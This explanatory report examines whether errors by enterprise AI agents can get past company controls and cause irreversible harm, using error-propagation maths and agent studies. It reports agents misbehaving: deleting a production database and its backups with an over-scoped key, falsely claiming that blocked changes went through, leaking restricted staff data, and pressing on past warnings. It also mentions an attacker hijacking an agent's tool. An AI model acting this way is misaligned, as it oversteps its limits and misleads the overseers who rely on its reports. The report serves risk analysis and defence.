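# Whether an enterprise AI agent's error can cause irreversible harm despite existing controls

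## What an enterprise AI agent does and what the claim asserts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that other software runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks as well as produce text. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An enterprise agent works inside a company's own systems. Depending on which systems the company has connected, it may only read documents and sort support tickets, or it may change databases, write to customers and pay bills.

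The claim is that a mistake by an enterprise AI agent, with no attacker involved, can get past a company's existing controls and cause harm that nobody can undo. The harm may be to the company's money, somebody's health or safety, or a reputation.

A hypothetical furniture maker receives about 4,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an agent to reconcile them. For each invoice, the agent finds the purchase order and the delivery record, compares all three documents and enters the result in the ledger. If they agree and the amount is below £50,000, it also instructs the bank to pay.

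### The loop, the tools and the keys

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome, then repeats the cycle. Under the study's definition, a system without such a loop is not an agent.

The model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as look up a supplier or pay money into an account. The software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a working version of this loop for developers. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. A simple question may take two or three turns, while a complex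 job can take dozens of tool calls, and the model uses each result to decide what to do next.

To pay one invoice, the furniture maker's agent opens the email, searches the supplier list, fetches the order and the delivery record, calls the bank, updates the ledger and reports that the invoice is paid. The agent relies entirely on the text that its tools return, which can mislead it even when the tools work correctly. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to report on defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, found no rows under it in the database, and reported excellent quality and no defects. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong action that produces a plausible result and no error message.

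An agent also needs credentials to act on a company's systems. These are the passwords or digital keys that identify an authorised user. A bank that receives a valid key and a well-formed order will normally pay, even if the order rests on an incorrect match. A key may also permit more than its owner realises. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of the company PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds while working on a routine task. The agent used a key that was meant for managing internet domains but also gave it control over live systems.

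How much an agent can do and how freely it decides are separate matters. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls them action-space and autonomy. The furniture maker could restrict the agent's action-space by letting it read the accounts but not change them, or its autonomy by having a clerk confirm every payment. It does neither for payments below £50,000, because it bought the agent to save the clerk's time.

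### A wrong answer and a wrong action

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational. If a chatbot gives bad advice and the user notices and discards it, nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failure changes the state of another system, such as by making a payment, and editing the text that triggered the payment can't reverse it. *Never the Number* (2026) makes the similar point that a right figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened.

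The contrast is a little too simple. The factory agent only gave an answer, but a manager could not have told from that answer that anything was wrong, and might well have left a faulty station running. It matters more whether someone who could notice the error sees it before it takes effect. A clerk would have some chance of spotting a wrong payee if the furniture maker's agent only proposed payments, but when the agent pays directly, the first person to notice may be the supplier who wasn't paid.

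A company also cannot rely on the agent's closing message to learn what the agent did. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in simulated companies with working copies of products such as Salesforce and Slack. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, found in 290 of 2,304 answered runs. Typically, the system refused a change, and the model then told a customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. To find these false claims, somebody has to compare the model's answers with the log of tool calls.

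### The usual controls

A control is any measure meant to prevent, catch, limit or repair an error. Companies have seven common kinds at their disposal:

- Instructions are rules in the text that the model processes, such as "pay only invoices that match an order".
- Permissions are limits on what the agent's credentials can do, and the company's systems enforce them.
- Approval prompts hold an action back until a person agrees to it.
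- Automated checks test a tool call or its result, by fixed rules or with a second model.
- Monitoring gives staff logs and alerts about what the agent is doing.
- Backups are copies from which the company can restore its data.
- Insurance pays for some of the losses that remain.

Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, such as permissions, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences, for example through backups. They add assurance, meaning tests of whether the controls work, and foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, on which the others depend. For instance, if several agents share one set of credentials, a log may record that a payment went out without identifying who was accountable for it.

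Controls also differ in strength. An instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that the system enforces, above all for risky actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a session grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. Permissions are not lost this way, but when one blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

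Even a hard limit only checks whether an action is in scope, not whether it is right. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the thresholds for expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. This would stop a transfer ten times too large, but the limits alone would not stop the agent from accepting a mistaken expense claim that fell within them. The risk that remains once controls are in place is called residual risk, and IMDA believes there will always be some.

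### Error, attack and deliberate misbehaviour

Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays the wrong company because it matched the invoice to the wrong supplier. This is an error, meaning a step that departs from what the responsible people wanted and that no attacker caused.

An outsider may also have arranged the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a closely similar scenario. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The guidance separately covers deceptive behaviour, in which the system misrepresents its actions or conceals what it has found. A model might also, in principle, divert money to pursue an aim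 that nobody gave it.

The bank statement would look the same in each case, but the causes and remedies differ. An attacker searches for a gap in the controls and tries again after a failure, while an error hits the gap only by chance. Largely for this reason, Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats mistakes separately from misuse by people and from misalignment, its term for cases where the AI system itself is the adversary. It argues that when there is no adversary, testing and other standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk. It expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

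That is a serious objection to the view that such harm is common. It does not rule the harm out, and it depends on companies doing the engineering. Errors can also happen without anyone trying to cause them, so one could occur on any of the 4,000 invoices a month.

It is not always clear whether a failure counts as an error. For example, an agent may skip an approval that its instructions require, and IMDA lists such unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones. In this claim, both count as errors if no attacker caused them and nothing suggests that the agent had a hidden aim.

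### The claim in five premises

The furniture maker buys from two approved suppliers with similar names, Harlow Packaging and Harlow Packing. Harlow Packaging sends an invoice for £38,400. The agent searches the supplier list for "Harlow", selects the wrong record and pays Harlow Packing. Five things must be true for this error to support the claim.

1. An error survives. The bank accepts the payment, no error message appears, and the agent moves on to the next invoice.
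2. It spreads. The ledger now lists the invoice as paid, so the agent answers the supplier's reminders by saying that the money has gone out, and the finance team plans its cash on a false figure. Such a spread is a cascade.
3. It reaches an action that cannot be undone, meaning roughly that nobody can reverse the effect or make it good in time. Harlow Packing goes bankrupt with the £38,400 in its account, and the money is lost among its debts.
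4. The controls miss it. The invoice did match an order, as the instructions demand. The amount was too small for an approval prompt, the automated check confirmed only that the payee was an approved supplier, and the monitoring looks for unfamiliar payees. A backup can restore the ledger but not the money, and the insurance covers fraud, of which there was none.
5. The risk assessment did not foresee it. The company had listed forged invoices and duplicate payments, and had not thought of a mix-up between two genuine suppliers.

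The items in the list need not happen in the order listed. Here the payment goes out at the start, and the spread is harmful because it takes up the days when the company might have recovered the money.

Any of the premises can be false, and companies can act to make them false. A check that compared the payee with the supplier named on the order would have stopped this payment. The claim is about the controls a company has, which may be much weaker than the controls it could have. A company can also bar an agent from certain actions. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA describes, lets its support agent reset passwords without an engineer, requires an engineer's approval for partly reversible changes, and bars the agent from production deployments and security changes. This prevents the agent from directly making the third premise true through the barred actions, provided that someone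 has classified the actions correctly.

Unlike the other premises, which describe an event, the fifth describes what the company knew beforehand. The harm does not depend on this premise, because a company can foresee a mix-up between suppliers, accept the risk and still lose the money. Foresight matters because a company that has never considered a harm cannot deliberately guard against it or decide that it is tolerable.

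### Whether it can happen and how often it does

One well-documented case in which all five premises hold is enough to show that an agent's error can cause irreversible harm despite existing controls. Uneventful runs can't rule this out, however many there are. The PocketOS deletion is a candidate, but it counts only if all five premises held, including that nobody could later recover the data.

Estimating how often harm occurs requires counting both the harmful cases and all the runs in which harm could have occurred. Incident reports record some of the harmful cases but almost never the total number of runs. Reid and colleagues write that there is often no consensus even on how to measure the frequency of single-agent failures.

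People confuse the two questions in both directions. They take a vivid incident as evidence that such incidents are common, or a clean record as evidence that they cannot occur. An example with invented numbers shows why the second inference is wrong. If each payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going irrecoverably wrong, independently of the others, the furniture maker, which makes 48,000 payments a year, has a 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^48,000, or about 38%, chance of at least one such loss in a year. It will probably have none that year, but the expected total across a hundred companies like it is 48.

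Failure rates in test environments do not measure how often enterprise agents go wrong. Sadon and colleagues found a violation in 918 of their 2,304 answered runs, or 40%, but they built into every task a feature that could lead an agent astray. In 266 runs, the violation was following text that the researchers had planted, which is closer to an attack than to an error. They also blocked every change before it took effect, so the figure counts wrong attempts and does not show how many would have got past a company's controls. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an older test without attackers, in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But a language model imitated the tools in that test, and the failures again had no real consequences.

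A deployment rate would also depend on which deployments it includes. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies mostly used agents where a person or a program could check the output, or kept them to narrow, high-volume tasks under strict guardrails. The furniture maker's agent pays suppliers without human review, so it has more freedom than most deployed agents, and an average across all deployments could badly understate its risk.

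## How a mistaken step survives inside one agent's run

When the furniture maker's agent picks the wrong Harlow, nobody at the company knows yet. The agent may still notice, because each later step adds text that might expose the mistake. Whether the error survives depends on how often the agent makes errors and how often it catches them.

### The chance of a flawless run

The simplest model ignores the possibility of catching a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

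*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for task length. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete without error with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

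The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same whatever happened before and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and real agents violate both. One mistake can make the next more likely. Agents can also recover: if an agent misspells a supplier's name, finds nothing and searches again, the mistake does no damage. So p^n gives the chance of a flawless run, which can be far lower than the chance of a good result. To judge the risk of harm, a company needs to know which errors remain when the agent takes a consequential action.

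### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose the agent makes a new error with probability e at each step, and each later step catches an outstanding error with probability c. An error that is k steps old has survived k chances of being caught, so it is still there with probability (1 − c)^k. Adding up the contributions of the current step and all earlier ones gives the expected number of uncorrected errors:

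e + e(1 − c) + e(1 − c)^2 + e(1 − c)^3 + …

In a long run this sum approaches e/c. If e is 1% and c is 20%, the sum is 0.05, which means an average of one uncorrected error for every twenty runs at any given moment. If c is only 5%, the sum is 0.2, or one for every five runs. The agent makes mistakes equally often in both cases, but an error lasts 5 steps on average in the first and 20 in the second.

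The chance of a flawless run shrinks towards zero as a task gets longer, whereas e/c levels off. That is reassuring for long tasks, but some actions follow a mistake before the agent is likely to correct it. After choosing the wrong supplier record, the furniture maker's agent takes only two steps, fetching the order and the delivery record, before it calls the bank. It could therefore pay the wrong company even if it corrects most of its errors within the hour. The mistake reaches the bank with probability 0.8^2, or 64%, if c is 20%, and with probability 0.95^2, or about 90%, if c is 5%.

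*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring c. It examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. The remaining errors were still there when the recordings ended.

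Agents seem to catch some errors quickly and others not at all, so a single value of c fits badly. Suppose an agent can never catch one in ten of its errors, and c is 20% for the rest. With e at 1%, the expected number of catchable errors still present levels off at 0.009/0.2, or 0.045. The expected number of uncatchable errors keeps growing, reaching 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 1,000. On a long run, the share of errors that the agent cannot detect therefore matters far more than how fast it catches the rest. The true share is probably below the 48% that Duan and colleagues found unrecovered, because some of those runs may have ended before the agent had time to recover.

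### Errors that raise no alarm

An agent is least likely to detect an error when its tools report success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) contrasts these silent failures with clean ones, in which the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent can try again.

Whether a mistaken step produces an error message or goes unnoticed can depend on how the agent expresses the action. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 code files, shifting or reformatting the code before each edit arrived, as might happen when a colleague has worked on the file in the meantime. When the code had shifted by a single line, edits that identified their target by line number overwrote the wrong lines without any error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced, and required an exact and unique match, never changed the wrong place. They often failed to apply, but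 the agent was notified when they did. A looser matching rule applied far more of the edits, but had a silent failure rate of 2.3%, which rose to 39% when one edit changed several places at once.

The same principle could help in an accounts department. If an agent pays "the first Harlow in the list", the payment system has nothing to check that choice against. If the system also required the supplier's tax number from the invoice, a wrong choice would produce a mismatch, and the payment would fail with an error instead of going unnoticed to the wrong supplier.

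Althoubi also built a check for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer's operating system. Before a command runs, the check tests whether it is well formed, the program exists, and the program's help text lists the chosen options. In a test with 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The rate of wrong flags fell to 7.0% when the check gave no result for one ambiguous type of option.

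Four-fifths of those test commands were invalid, far more than a working agent would produce. If 10 commands in 1,000 were invalid, the check would flag nearly all 10, but also 99 of the 990 valid ones, and staff might soon ignore it. Althoubi addresses this by blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two tests, which caught half of the errors with no false alarms, and issuing a warning when it fails only the third.

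Like a permission, the check does not test whether the command is the right one, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes.

### Proceeding without asking

Some errors begin when an agent lacks information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how the agent fills the gap with a guess, builds later steps on that guess, and leaves no record that the information was missing. Once the furniture maker's agent has chosen the wrong supplier record, it takes the bank details from that record and treats that company as the supplier from then on. The later steps are correct given the earlier one, so the agent has little reason to recheck it. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 55 studies of agent failures, found that existing repair methods often treat a failed action without tracing it to the faulty reasoning behind it.

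Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame what they call compliance bias, the incentive for agents to proceed without good grounds. Standard tests reward completed tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looked it up, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. Their remedy is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next tool call when a required input is missing, the agent cannot confirm the current state of the system, or nobody has approved this particular commitment. The agent then asks a specific question, makes one limited check or hands the case to a person.

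In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still went through. Its usability score on legitimate, authorised scenarios was 75–92%, and the disruption to ordinary work could tempt a busy company to switch the pauses off.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how well agents judge for themselves when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated business and personal software. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, two contradictory records, or an unverified instruction with drastic consequences. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about.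 The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

Agents were no more likely to hold back when a task would change a record than when it only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

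In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning in a tool result and carried on. Information that exposes an error may therefore reach the agent without leading to a correction, which bears directly on c. However, every pair contained a trap, so these results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work.

Asking the same model to redo a step is only a partial remedy, because it may repeat its mistake. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), two small models attempted each mathematics and programming problem 24 times without memory of their earlier attempts. Between 40.5% and 78.0% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer, depending on the model and the type of problem. A second attempt that agrees with the first is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent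 opinions.

### How earlier mistakes breed new ones

So far e has been a constant, but it may change after a mistake because a language model produces each step from the text before it, which then includes the mistake.

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with an easy task. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, it gets one of the words and must add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the small models, answering without first reasoning in writing, had a less than 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Much larger models remained almost perfectly accurate after a long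 history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

The study also found that Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were an exception, as they were equally accurate whether or not the history contained errors. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not affect accuracy. An agent in the middle of a payment often has to use its earlier results, so the exception may not apply there.

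Later studies suggest that reasoning does not fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included failed attempts at a problem in the text given to 11 models, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to contain structurally similar errors. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-verification removed the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that both ordinary and reasoning models were less accurate after making more mistakes, although the pattern was weaker in programming tasks. This last result is a correlation, and harder problems could cause both the early and the late mistakes.

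Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ruled out that explanation for one small model, Qwen3-8B, in a text simulation of household chores. They stopped runs partway and resumed each from the same situation with the same number of actions left, but with one to three failed actions and their error messages added to the history. The success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. This effect is modest and much smaller than the raw difference between runs with and without errors. In the same simulation, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of its error-free runs and 33.3% of its runs with errors, but much of that gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

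To include this effect in the earlier calculation, suppose each uncorrected error adds an amount a to the chance of a new error at every step. When the number of uncorrected errors, M, has settled, the agent catches as many errors per step as it makes, so cM = e + aM, and M = e/(c − a). With e at 1%, c at 5% and an invented value of 2% for a, the expected number rises from 0.2 to 0.33. With c at 20%, it rises only from 0.05 to 0.056. Self-conditioning is thus mainly a danger for agents that correct themselves poorly. If a reaches c, the number never settles, and one error can set off a cascade within a single run.

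A company might respond by deleting old text from the agent's history. This helped in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where the model needed only the latest total. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested tasks that included tracking several account balances and found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the agent saw only a shortened history, presumably because the cut also removed information the agent still needed.

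### Whether agents get less reliable as a task goes on

If one error makes others more likely, agents should fail at a higher rate late in a task than early on. If agents settle into a task and correct their mistakes, the rate should fall. Researchers have tried to find out which happens using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared agents' success with the time people needed for the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

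Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple rule fits these data reasonably well. The agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

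In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change during a task had found that a declining rate fit best for every model. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

But the failure rate may only appear to decline, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved in November. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate is then 60% for one-hour tasks and 45% for two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, 60% success over one hour would imply 36% over two, so the agent appears to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate within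 each task never changes. A curve of success against task length therefore cannot show whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

Zhao then had the model Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple calculations, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model showed a larger drop. These calculations didn't involve tools, so the result may not transfer to enterprise agents, but it shows that a model can be less reliable on the same steps when they are part of a longer task.

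Mittal also measured accuracy within runs, using nine models that were old or small by 2026 standards. The formula p^n, which assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, described overall success rates better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. So the formula can fit overall success rates even where its assumption is false, which makes success rates on whole tasks a poor guide for a company that needs 99.9% reliability. Zhao recommends also recording, at fixed checkpoints, whether each run is still correct.

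### Better models and longer tasks

Stronger models make fewer errors and correct more of them, so a sceptic can object that these problems are temporary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and that models had become markedly better at adapting to their mistakes. In the addition task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could process 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for the next-best model. Duan and colleagues compared three models on browser and desktop tasks. The model with the most errors made about 1.9 per run and recovered from 46% of them, while the other two made at most one per run and recovered from 61% and 66%.

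Developers can also train models to recover from errors. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen and Gao (2026) trained a model to reach a valid solution starting from the opening parts of its own failed attempts, which taught it to notice and correct its mistakes.

The usual reply is that companies give a better agent longer tasks and wider access. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step while tasks grow from 100 steps to 1,000, the agent still makes one error per task on average. The expected number of uncorrected errors at any given step, e/c, is a tenth as large, but the run has ten times as many steps at which such an error could affect an important action. Wider access also makes more of the agent's actions important.

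This reply depends on what companies choose to do, and most of those that Reid and colleagues consulted still tightly restricted their agents. The furniture maker could likewise keep its agent on invoices alone, in which case a tenfold fall in the error rate would mean about a tenth as many wrong payments.

Better performance also does not guarantee better judgement about when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same developers. Later Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek lines became better at acting but worse at holding back.

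Training may also reduce some errors much more than others. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for tool calls that the system could execute, and Qwen3-8B's success rate in the household simulation rose from 31.2% to 41.2%. The reward works because a failed call produces an error message. A payment to the wrong supplier produces none, so this kind of training would reward it. As models improve, such silent failures may well make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

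## How an error passes between agents and organisations

The furniture maker could divide its invoice work among four agents, one to match invoices to suppliers, one to make payments, one to answer suppliers' emails and one to forecast the company's cash. When the matching agent picks the wrong Harlow, it sends the payment agent only "invoice matched, Harlow Packing, £38,400". The message omits that the search returned two suppliers called Harlow, so the payment agent has less information than the matching agent had.

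An error can pass between agents in a handover, when one agent's output becomes another agent's premise. More agents may then act on the error, but each may also catch it. The outcome depends largely on what information travels with the output and how the company connects its agents.

### What a handover leaves out

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated company workflows and analysed 1,158 runs, using ten models for each workflow. No run involved an outside attack on the agents' instructions. In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that they would personally support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer database, prepare a sales forecast and email the customer.

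The first summary misstated how certain the matter was in 137 of 146 cases but misstated the decision itself in only 3. The decision was wrong in the customer database in 43 of 150 cases, and the final email gave the customer a wrong approval or submission status in 38 of 150 runs. It seems that the summary left out the uncertainty and later agents then recorded a decision nobody had made.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in logs from other researchers' systems. In one case, an agent reported that it still had to install a library before it could run a test, but included the output it expected from the test. The planning agent treated this prediction as a real test result and declared the repair verified.

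A common remedy is the structured handover, a form with fixed fields in place of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would find those two fields empty and ask for the missing details.

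A form can also hide doubt if it has no field for recording it. In the discount workflow, the decision most often first went wrong in the status field of the customer database. The furniture maker's form would need a field for the number of suppliers that matched the search, as well as one for the supplier's name.

Agents can also pass on an error without sending a message. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

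### The same error in a chain, a hub and a reviewed group

In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. If each later agent has a 30% chance of catching an inherited error, the chance that three of them all miss it is 0.7^3, or 34%. A longer chain should therefore stop more errors, provided that the agents check what they receive and that none of them acts on the error first. At the furniture maker, the payment agent is second in the chain, so the forecasting agent, which comes later, would catch an error too late to stop the payment.

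In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors weaken as they pass along a chain of AI models. Two or three models in turn wrote and revised answers on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims. The average score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last in 250 chains of three models, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in 250 chains of two. From one model to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, 21.3% were errors that persisted, and 7.3% were errors that grew worse.

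In their revisions, the models also deleted or overcorrected 15.2% of the claims, and factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement came from the order of the models. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, always came first in these chains, and Llama 3, which had the best, always came last in the chains of three. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 for the same model in first place. Revising others' work instead of starting afresh lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, less than the 0.15 in the main result.

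Each model in that experiment received the original question and every earlier answer, so it had the means to spot a mistake. Agents in a company may receive much less information. In another workflow by Ma and colleagues, an employee puts a question to a relay agent, which consults a specialist agent with wider access to company records. Over 90 runs, the specialist disclosed restricted information, such as staff performance ratings, 73 times, and the relay passed it to an unauthorised employee in 70 runs. The specialist had a channel for asking what the employee was allowed to see, but never used it.

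The discount workflow did better, catching 60 of 96 handover errors before they reached the customer, so a company can't assume that errors are caught at the same rate in every handover. After the researchers attached the employee's permissions to the request, the relay leaked no restricted information in 20 new runs with one model, and the employee still received an answer every time.

In a hub, one agent assigns work to the others and collects their results. If the hub picks the wrong Harlow, the agents for payments, emails and forecasts all receive the mistake at once. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this kind of spread like an infection. In each round, an agent adopts an error from a neighbour at rate β and drops an error it already holds at rate δ. A new error grows at first if

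β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is a number calculated from the map of who receives whose messages. For a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so an error can travel down the line but does not multiply. For a hub that exchanges messages with nine other agents, ρ is 3, and for ten agents that all exchange messages, it is 9. With β at 0.1, the agents around the hub must drop more than 30% of their errors per round to prevent growth, and the fully connected agents more than 90%.

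The threshold resembles the one for a single agent, whose errors multiply when they cause new errors faster than the agent catches them. In the hub that *From Spark to Fire* simulated, the best-fitting value of δ was zero, and the error reached every agent.

A hub can also act as a reviewer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each do one part of a job and independently get it wrong with probability p. If any uncaught error makes the job fail, the probability of failure without a reviewer is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 9.6% for ten agents and a p of 1%. If a reviewer sees all the parts and catches 70% of the errors, the probability drops to 3.0%.

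*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* divides such figures by p, the failure rate of a single agent, and calls the result error amplification. Here it is 9.6 without the reviewer and 3.0 with one. This comparison makes the single agent look better than it should, because it would also have ten chances to go wrong if it did all ten parts itself.

The measured ratios vary widely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a hub. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares single agents with several group designs, the groups' error rate per task was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of failure rates could reach 17.2 only if the single agent failed on fewer than 6% of its tasks. The larger factors must therefore either come from very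 easy tasks or measure something other than failed tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* finds, on both of its measures, that designs with verification contain errors better than independent agents. A company can rely on that ranking more safely than on any single multiplier.

Review can also fail because the work doesn't reach the right reviewer. In a contract-review workflow, Ma and colleagues gave only one of the reviewers the company policy that exposed the contract's decisive flaw. The agents sent the contract elsewhere in 149 of 240 runs, often because another reviewer appeared more confident. The failure continued through every later stage to approval in only 6 runs. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure did the most to reduce misrouting and improve detection of the flaw.

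### Predicting how far an error will travel

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA, a method a company could use to identify which of its workflows spread errors before one of them does. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. They use many such pairs to estimate how strongly a change in one agent's output affects the next agent's input, and how strongly the change in input then affects the next agent's output.

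With invented numbers, suppose 90% of a change by the matching agent reaches the payment agent, which passes on 80% of it. This path contributes 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to the change in the final report. If a second path through the forecasting agent contributes 0.18, the total is 0.90. REPA tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevant content, so it uses matrices in place of single numbers:

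change in the result = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MB × planted change.

B describes where the error enters, M describes how the agents respond to it, and W describes what happens in one handover. The powers of W cover paths with two or more handovers, up to the longest path, L. C selects the final output.

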